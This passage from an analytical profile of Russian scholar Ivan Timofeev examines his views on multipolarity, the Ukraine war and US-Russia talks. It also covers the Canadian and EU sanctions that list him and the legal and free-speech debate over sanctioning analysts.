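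A more basic disagreement is about what Russia wants. The Munich Security Conference's 2025 annual report argued that Moscow claims a sphere of influence over the entire former Soviet Union. It added that the claim may reach further, because in December 2021 Russia proposed that NATO essentially withdraw from Central and Eastern Europe. It also quoted Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council in 2024, on how a powerful state's "strategic fronts" extend beyond its borders. On this view, NATO grew because Russia's neighbours feared Russia, and stopping that growth would not have satisfied Moscow.

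Timofeev answered in the interview that Russia does not want imperial expansion and that Ukraine is a special case, produced by the Soviet collapse and by "time mines" laid long before it. The first claim is hard to accept after Russia declared four more Ukrainian regions its own in 2022. The second is stronger, because Moscow has not annexed land from any other neighbour, though it keeps troops in parts of Georgia and Moldova against the wishes of their governments. But treating Ukraine as a special case does not explain why Moscow demanded that NATO pull its forces out of countries from Estonia to Bulgaria, and the Munich analysts explain that demand better than he does.

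In an interview, Timofeev described the officials of the United States, Britain and some EU countries as skilled, well informed and mostly rational, with little corruption. He and his interviewer agreed that Russian commentators often portray Western governments as run by freaks, which Timofeev called dangerous because it leads Russia to underestimate its rivals. He worried that today's leaders have no memory of a great war, unlike Brezhnev and the elder George Bush, who had both served in one. He also feared that politicians had stopped reading long texts, citing Donald Trump's preference for Twitter over the CIA's daily brief. He was unimpressed by the argument, increasingly common in Russia, that Google Translate makes it pointless to study Chinese or rarer languages.

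### "Asynchronous Multipolarity"

Timofeev makes his broadest claim about world order in the title essay of his 2025 collection, an essay he first published in May 2023. Russian diplomats have called for a multipolar world, one with several centres of power, since the late 1990s. Timofeev thought the phrase had in some ways come to describe an ideal future, although such a world had long been taking shape. In his view it had already arrived in some areas but not yet in others, and it could not arrive everywhere at once. He called this uneven change "asynchronous" and expected it to cause friction between the parts moving at different speeds.

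The argument begins with the American theorist Kenneth Waltz, who made "polarity" a standard term in the late 1970s. Waltz held that the distribution of power among states largely explains their behavior. A system with one dominant state is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. According to Timofeev, Waltz's school measured power mainly by military strength, reasoning that a state unable to defend itself can lose everything else. Timofeev thought the Soviet Union refuted this, because it had built an impressive army but collapsed due to its economy and other internal problems. So he compared states in several areas.

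He argued that the world has long been multipolar in military power. The United States has the best-trained forces and can send them anywhere. (Its share of world military spending was about two-fifths, although he wrote that it spent more than all other countries combined.) But it cannot start a war with China or Russia without risking unacceptable losses, and even North Korea or Iran would do it serious damage. Other powers face similar limits. He wrote that Western aid had made Russia's aims in Ukraine harder to achieve, just as Russian aid to the Syrian government had blocked the plans of its opponents. The Syrian example no longer held when the collection reprinted the essay in 2025, because rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

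The ranking changes when countries are compared by the resources they have to fund their armies. The United States and China can both expand their forces much further, and India's capacity is growing. Timofeev calls Germany, Japan and South Korea "sleeping" powers. They lived for decades under American protection and could afford far larger forces. Poland and Ukraine are arming faster than their own economies allow, in Ukraine's case mostly at other countries' expense.

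Finance lags most. Russia has had to abandon Western currencies, but China, India and most other countries still use the dollar and the payment routes built around it. This idea probably came from his research on why companies obey American sanctions. Technology is similar, though less one-sided. China has made a "powerful leap", but supply chains across the world still contain Western licences, know-how and components, and most countries are in no hurry to remove them. American digital platforms remain central to the global network, except in China and Russia, which have built their own. He suggested that the two countries might sell such platforms to others who want "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their own online services.

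He was least sure about soft power, the ability to attract others, because nobody can measure it well. Western universities, journals, films and the English language still have enormous reach. He observed that even in Russia, people had not given up an effectively Western way of life because of the conflict.

Timofeev credited Russia with raw materials, one of the world's ten largest economies, and advanced missile, nuclear and space technology. Its weaknesses, in his view, were inefficient administration, continuing corruption, and a shortage of engineers and skilled industrial workers that emigration in 2022 had made worse. He argued that forced modernisation on Stalin's model would fail because Russia no longer has the population, the ideology or the reserve of trained officials for it. He also thought that joining the Western-led economy without conditions had been a dead end. He concluded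 that Russia needed a large industrial modernisation "on different principles", which he left mostly undefined. He thought Russia could remain a major military power for the foreseeable future, but that the war and the break with the West would demand effort beyond its means.

In a 2023 essay, Timofeev wrote that only the United States and China combine material power with a developed political philosophy of world affairs, while Russia so far has a set of vague and sometimes contradictory ideas.

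The weak point of the theory is its test for military multipolarity. Timofeev counts the world as multipolar because the United States cannot attack certain countries without unacceptable losses. By that standard, North Vietnam would have been a pole in 1970, when the world is generally considered to have been bipolar. A country can be hard to conquer without being able to organise a region or defeat a rival far from home, and only the United States and, increasingly, China have that ability. The military order may therefore be closer to bipolar, and less different from the other areas, than he thinks.

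The Munich Security Conference also raises a moral objection. Russian leaders present multipolarity as a fairer and more inclusive order, but the conference thought their version looked more like "a new imperialist Concert of Europe", a reference to the great powers that managed the continent in the nineteenth century. This objection applies more to the official doctrine than to Timofeev's essay, in which he measures who has power and makes few promises about how they will use it. Still, he describes medium-sized and small countries mainly as places that great powers support or restrain.

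### The United States, Europe and the talks

Timofeev expects the conflict between Russia and the West to last for decades, wherever the front line in Ukraine ends up. In 2022 he compared Russia's future place in Europe to that of North Korea, though Russia would have far greater resources, and doubted whether Ukraine could become a European South Korea. He reacted coolly to Donald Trump's return because he expects the conflict to be long.

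In December 2024, a month before Trump's inauguration, Timofeev told an audience at RIAC to have no illusions. According to TASS's *New US administration does not guarantee solution of Ukrainian crisis* (2024), he recalled that Trump had taken a hard line on Russia in his first term, when conditions were easier. He expected Washington to press for a ceasefire but saw little benefit for Moscow, since Ukraine would rearm and could later choose whether to fight again, while the sanctions would stay. His fear about Ukraine is reasonable, though Russia would rearm as well. A few days later he published an essay that blamed the United States for spoiling diplomacy over the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, in Iran's case by leaving the 2015 agreement. He added that Iran and North Korea had played for time in pursuit of their own aims.

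By March 2025 Russia and the United States were talking, and Timofeev was somewhat hopeful. He wrote that an agreement on Ukraine would lower the risk of nuclear escalation, but he did not expect it to revive arms control, because Washington would want China in any new treaty and China was unwilling to join. He expected countries to compete more on the quality of their weapons than on the number. Some Russian experts had by then proposed preventive strikes, including nuclear ones, on NATO countries. Timofeev noted that these proposals had not been acted on and recommended caution.

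That hope had faded by August 2026, when he told Kommersant, a Moscow business daily, that the consultations with the Americans were producing no practical result. After Russian, American and Ukrainian delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large exchange of prisoners, he told the state news site Vesti that the war would not end without several more rounds of talks. He said Russia flatly rejected truces and temporary ceasefires and wanted only a "reliable and full-fledged peace", which would take time to reach, and the fighting would continue in the meantime. He also thought Moscow would insist on legally binding documents to formalise the new territorial arrangement.

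He phrased the last point as a forecast ("I think") of what the Russian side would do. The forecast was accurate, but he did not ask whether the demand was wise or whether any Ukrainian government could agree to it. In December 2021 he had asked that kind of question about his own government's options.

His view of the EU has hardened. In 2018 he warned Russians against treating Europeans as Washington's vassals, because European sanctions were milder than American ones. In November 2026 he called the EU's position hostile, tougher than America's and set on "war to a victorious end", and expected no change. A week later he said that Brussels had gained some political weight but still depended on Washington, which still led what he called the Euro-Atlantic orchestra. The two statements are compatible, because European governments don't need American permission to pay for Ukraine's defence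 or refuse to talk to Moscow, but they cannot easily replace American weapons and intelligence or settle the war without Washington.

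## Canadian and EU sanctions against him

Canada added Timofeev to its Russia sanctions list on 9 November 2023, about six months after he took over RIAC. The European Union listed him on 15 December 2025. Both objected mainly to what he writes and says in public, and neither accused him of hacking, espionage or profiting from the war.

### Canada's listing

The Canadian order covers nine people and six organisations. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2023) lists Timofeev directly after Igor Ivanov, then RIAC's president. Two other foreign policy scholars in the order, Dmitry Suslov and Andrey Sushentsov, later joined him on the EU list. The organisations include the newspaper *Izvestia*, the television channel REN-TV and a law institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, but not RIAC.

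The order bars anyone in Canada, and any Canadian abroad, from dealing in his property, supplying him with goods or providing him with financial services, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian sanctions related to Russia*. He also cannot enter Canada. Anyone who knowingly breaks the ban, such as a Canadian bank that handles his money, faces criminal penalties, which go up to five years in prison.

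Officials published no reason for choosing Timofeev in particular. They described the nine as media pundits, "journalists" and "researchers" (the quotation marks are theirs) who had actively spread Russian disinformation about the war, going back to the seizure of Crimea. It is not publicly known which of his articles they had in mind, or whether they knew that in December 2021 he had argued against an invasion.

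They also thought the people and organisations on the list probably had few links with Canada. This is hard to reconcile with their stated wish to impose "a direct economic cost on Russia". Their other aims, to expose propagandists and signal condemnation, were more realistic.

### The EU regime

The EU listed Timofeev under a sanctions regime that it created in October 2024 in response to Russian sabotage, cyberattacks, election interference and similar activities, often called hybrid threats. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), the main ground for listing is support for Russian government policies that threaten the stability, security or sovereignty of other countries, through one of several named activities, which include "information manipulation and interference".

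The original rule required the manipulation to be "coordinated". *Legal Opinion* (Colneric and Miron, 2025) notes that the Council, which represents the member governments, removed that word in May 2025. Before that, the Council would have needed to show that someone like Timofeev was part of a joint effort, which is hard to do from signed articles and interviews alone. The preamble of the 2024 decision still cites a definition of information manipulation as intentional, coordinated and "manipulative in character".

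EU member states must refuse a listed person entry and transit and freeze any assets the person has in the EU. Nobody in the EU may provide the person with money or other economic resources, directly or indirectly. National authorities can release funds for legal fees or basic needs such as food, rent and medicine, and can allow travel for urgent humanitarian reasons, court proceedings and certain official meetings. An ordinary think tank conference would not qualify, so Timofeev can no longer hold RIAC's semi-official talks in an EU country. Europeans may still read, quote and interview him.

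### The EU's reasons

The December 2025 package covered twelve people and two organisations. Timofeev was one of five people on the list with ties to the Valdai Club, along with Suslov, Sushentsov, the club's research director Fyodor Lukyanov and its chairman Andrey Bystritsky. The list also included three Russian military intelligence officers accused of cyberattacks and John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff accused of running fake news sites with deepfakes.

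The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) gives a separate statement of reasons for each person, and Timofeev's is among the narrower ones. Its legal charge concerns only harm to Ukraine, while the charges against Suslov and Sushentsov also mention the EU and its member states. The Council accused Lukyanov and Suslov, but not Timofeev, of instigating violent conflict.

The EU Council's statement begins with his positions, which it describes mostly accurately. He heads RIAC, runs a programme at Valdai and often writes for Russia in Global Affairs. The journal published his *Escalation of EU Energy Sanctions* (Timofeev, 2025) six days before the listing. The statement also calls him a commentator for state media. TASS has reported his remarks, but this does not show that it employs him.

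The Council's description of RIAC as "established by the Russian Foreign Ministry" is only partly right, and it makes the institute sound like a branch of the ministry. RIAC names the ministry as one of its five founders. A more exact description would hardly have helped Timofeev, because it would have included President Medvedev's order to create RIAC.

The Council wrote that he portrays the invasion as a defensive response to Western provocation. His interviews and essays largely support this description, and they also support the claim that he blames the West for escalation. In November 2025 Timofeev wrote that hawks in the Western camp had won over American policy and that Ukraine would suffer for their triumph.

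The claim that Timofeev calls Ukraine a Western "proxy" is harder to check because the Council put the word in quotation marks without saying where he had used it. It made the same charge against Lukyanov. Timofeev's account of the war comes close to the idea, but that does not confirm he used the word.

The Council went too far in writing that he "consistently" amplifies propaganda and "routinely" legitimises aggression, because he also warned against the invasion, was cautious about strikes on NATO countries and criticised Russian corruption. These positions do not offset what he has written about the causes of the war. But it is a matter of judgement whether he justifies Moscow's reasoning or merely explains it, and Russia's law against "discrediting" the army makes it harder to tell.

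The last charge is that he discredits Western sanctions and portrays them as acts of hostility. He does argue that they rarely change a hostile state's policy, and in the December article he saw no sign that China or India intended to comply with Western demands over Russian supplies. But he has also written about the damage sanctions do and why foreign companies obey them. Calling them hostile is not much of a distortion, since Canadian officials said one aim of the order that listed him was to impose "further costs on Russia".

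This charge is the weakest of all, because the effectiveness of sanctions is an ordinary research question on which Western scholars disagree too.

### His reply

In July 2026, RIAC published a page under Timofeev's name introducing his interview with the Chinese news site Guancha. Guancha's interviewer wrote that the EU had listed him "simply because" he had reached the academic conclusion that Russia's economy can adapt to sanctions. Timofeev himself said the sanctions had only made him "more famous".

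That conclusion does not appear in the EU text. Sanctions come up in the final clause of its factual reasons, after his posts and his description of the war, so Guancha left out most of the case against him. The complaint still has some merit, because "discrediting Western sanctions" is vague enough to cover a finding that Russia can adapt, and the Council did not explain the phrase. Canada gave no individual reason to compare with his account.

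### The dispute over sanctioning analysts

Members of the European Parliament wrote to the president of the European Council and the EU's foreign policy chief to object to the December listings (*Open Letter António Costa, Kaja Kallas*). Kallas (2026) replied that Russia manipulates information on an "industrial scale" with help from numerous media figures and commentators. She added that all member states had approved the listings, that the reasons were public, and that anyone listed could ask for the evidence and go to court. She did not discuss Timofeev or any other individual.

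Kallas also argued that freezing assets does not affect property rights, because the EU does not confiscate anything. That is hard to accept when the owner cannot use the money for years. Her argument for giving no advance warning was stronger, since a warning would let people move their assets out of the EU. This concern matters less for a scholar than for an oligarch, however, if the scholar's main loss is the freedom to travel.

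The fullest legal case against the sanctions regime is the opinion by Ninon Colneric, a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, and Alina Miron, a professor of international law. Two members of the European Parliament who oppose such sanctions commissioned it, and Colneric and Miron finished it six weeks before the Council listed Timofeev. They did not deny that disinformation threatens democracy, but argued that the EU may punish it only where the information is manifestly false and manifestly contributes to Russia's destabilising activities. They also thought people should have a hearing before the Council lists them.

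Much of their criticism concerns people who live in the EU, for whom an asset freeze can make paid work almost impossible. It applies fully to Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels whom the Council listed on the same day as Timofeev. Verfassungsblog's *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (2026) described him as stranded there without income or working bank accounts. The members of parliament singled out his case, and GIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Geneva, protested on behalf of at least six European nationals.

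Timofeev has attracted less sympathy, partly because he has less to lose, since he works in Moscow and can still publish there. But the free speech objection does not depend on nationality, so blaming NATO for the war is as legitimate an opinion for a Russian analyst as for a Swiss one.

The better argument for listing him is that he runs an institute with close ties to the Foreign Ministry and, most likely, state funding. A government that supports Ukraine could reasonably refuse him a visa on those grounds without judging his articles. When the EU announced the package, it stressed the analysts' work at institutions affiliated with the Kremlin, according to European Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025).

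The EU based Timofeev's listing on information manipulation but published little evidence for it. The Council identified no false statement, concealed sponsor or particular article. In Suslov's case, it at least cited his 2024 suggestion that Russia consider a "demonstrative nuclear explosion". The Council's file on Timofeev may contain more evidence, but it is not public.

### Court challenges and current status

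Timofeev does not appear to have challenged either listing in court. Xavier Moreau, a Franco-Russian businessman listed by the EU on the same day, challenged his, but the court dismissed the case because he filed it too late (Lester, 2026, *EU General Court finds Moreau's delisting application is out of time*). The court therefore did not rule on whether commentary of this kind is a lawful ground for sanctions. The usual deadline of about two months has also passed for Timofeev's original EU listing, although he could normally challenge a renewal separately.

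Earlier rulings give him only limited encouragement. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the ban on the broadcaster RT France, and in *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025) it rejected a challenge to broadcasting bans by companies that raised freedom of expression. But those cases concerned media outlets, and Colneric and Miron pointed out that the RT France judgment relied heavily on extreme urgency. The EU would find it harder to plead urgency for a listing made almost four years into the war.

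Both listings are probably still in force. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026) announced in October that the sanctions regime would run until 9 October 2027. The regime then covered 80 people and 20 organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* (2026), up from 47 people a year earlier. The Canadian foreign ministry's account of changes up to September 2026 does not mention anyone being removed from its list. Timofeev can apply for removal, but since February 2025 past conduct has been enough for a Canadian listing, so leaving RIAC would not automatically help him.

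### Effect on his work

Guancha reported that the sanctions seemed to have had little effect on his life or work. He has kept his post and continued to comment in the Russian press. Their effect on his Western contacts is harder to judge, because the war had already cut many of them. RIAC held its Istanbul round table in March 2023, before either listing and outside the EU. The travel ban keeps him from events such as the Alpbach forum in Austria, where he once spoke.

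The EU listing could also affect RIAC, even though it is not on the December list. The asset freeze extends to property that a listed person controls, and the payment ban includes indirect payments. A European foundation that wanted to fund a joint project would have to consider whether funding RIAC counted as indirectly paying Timofeev. It might well not, since RIAC has its own president and presidium, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against the project, which would be an example of the excessive compliance Timofeev has studied in banks.
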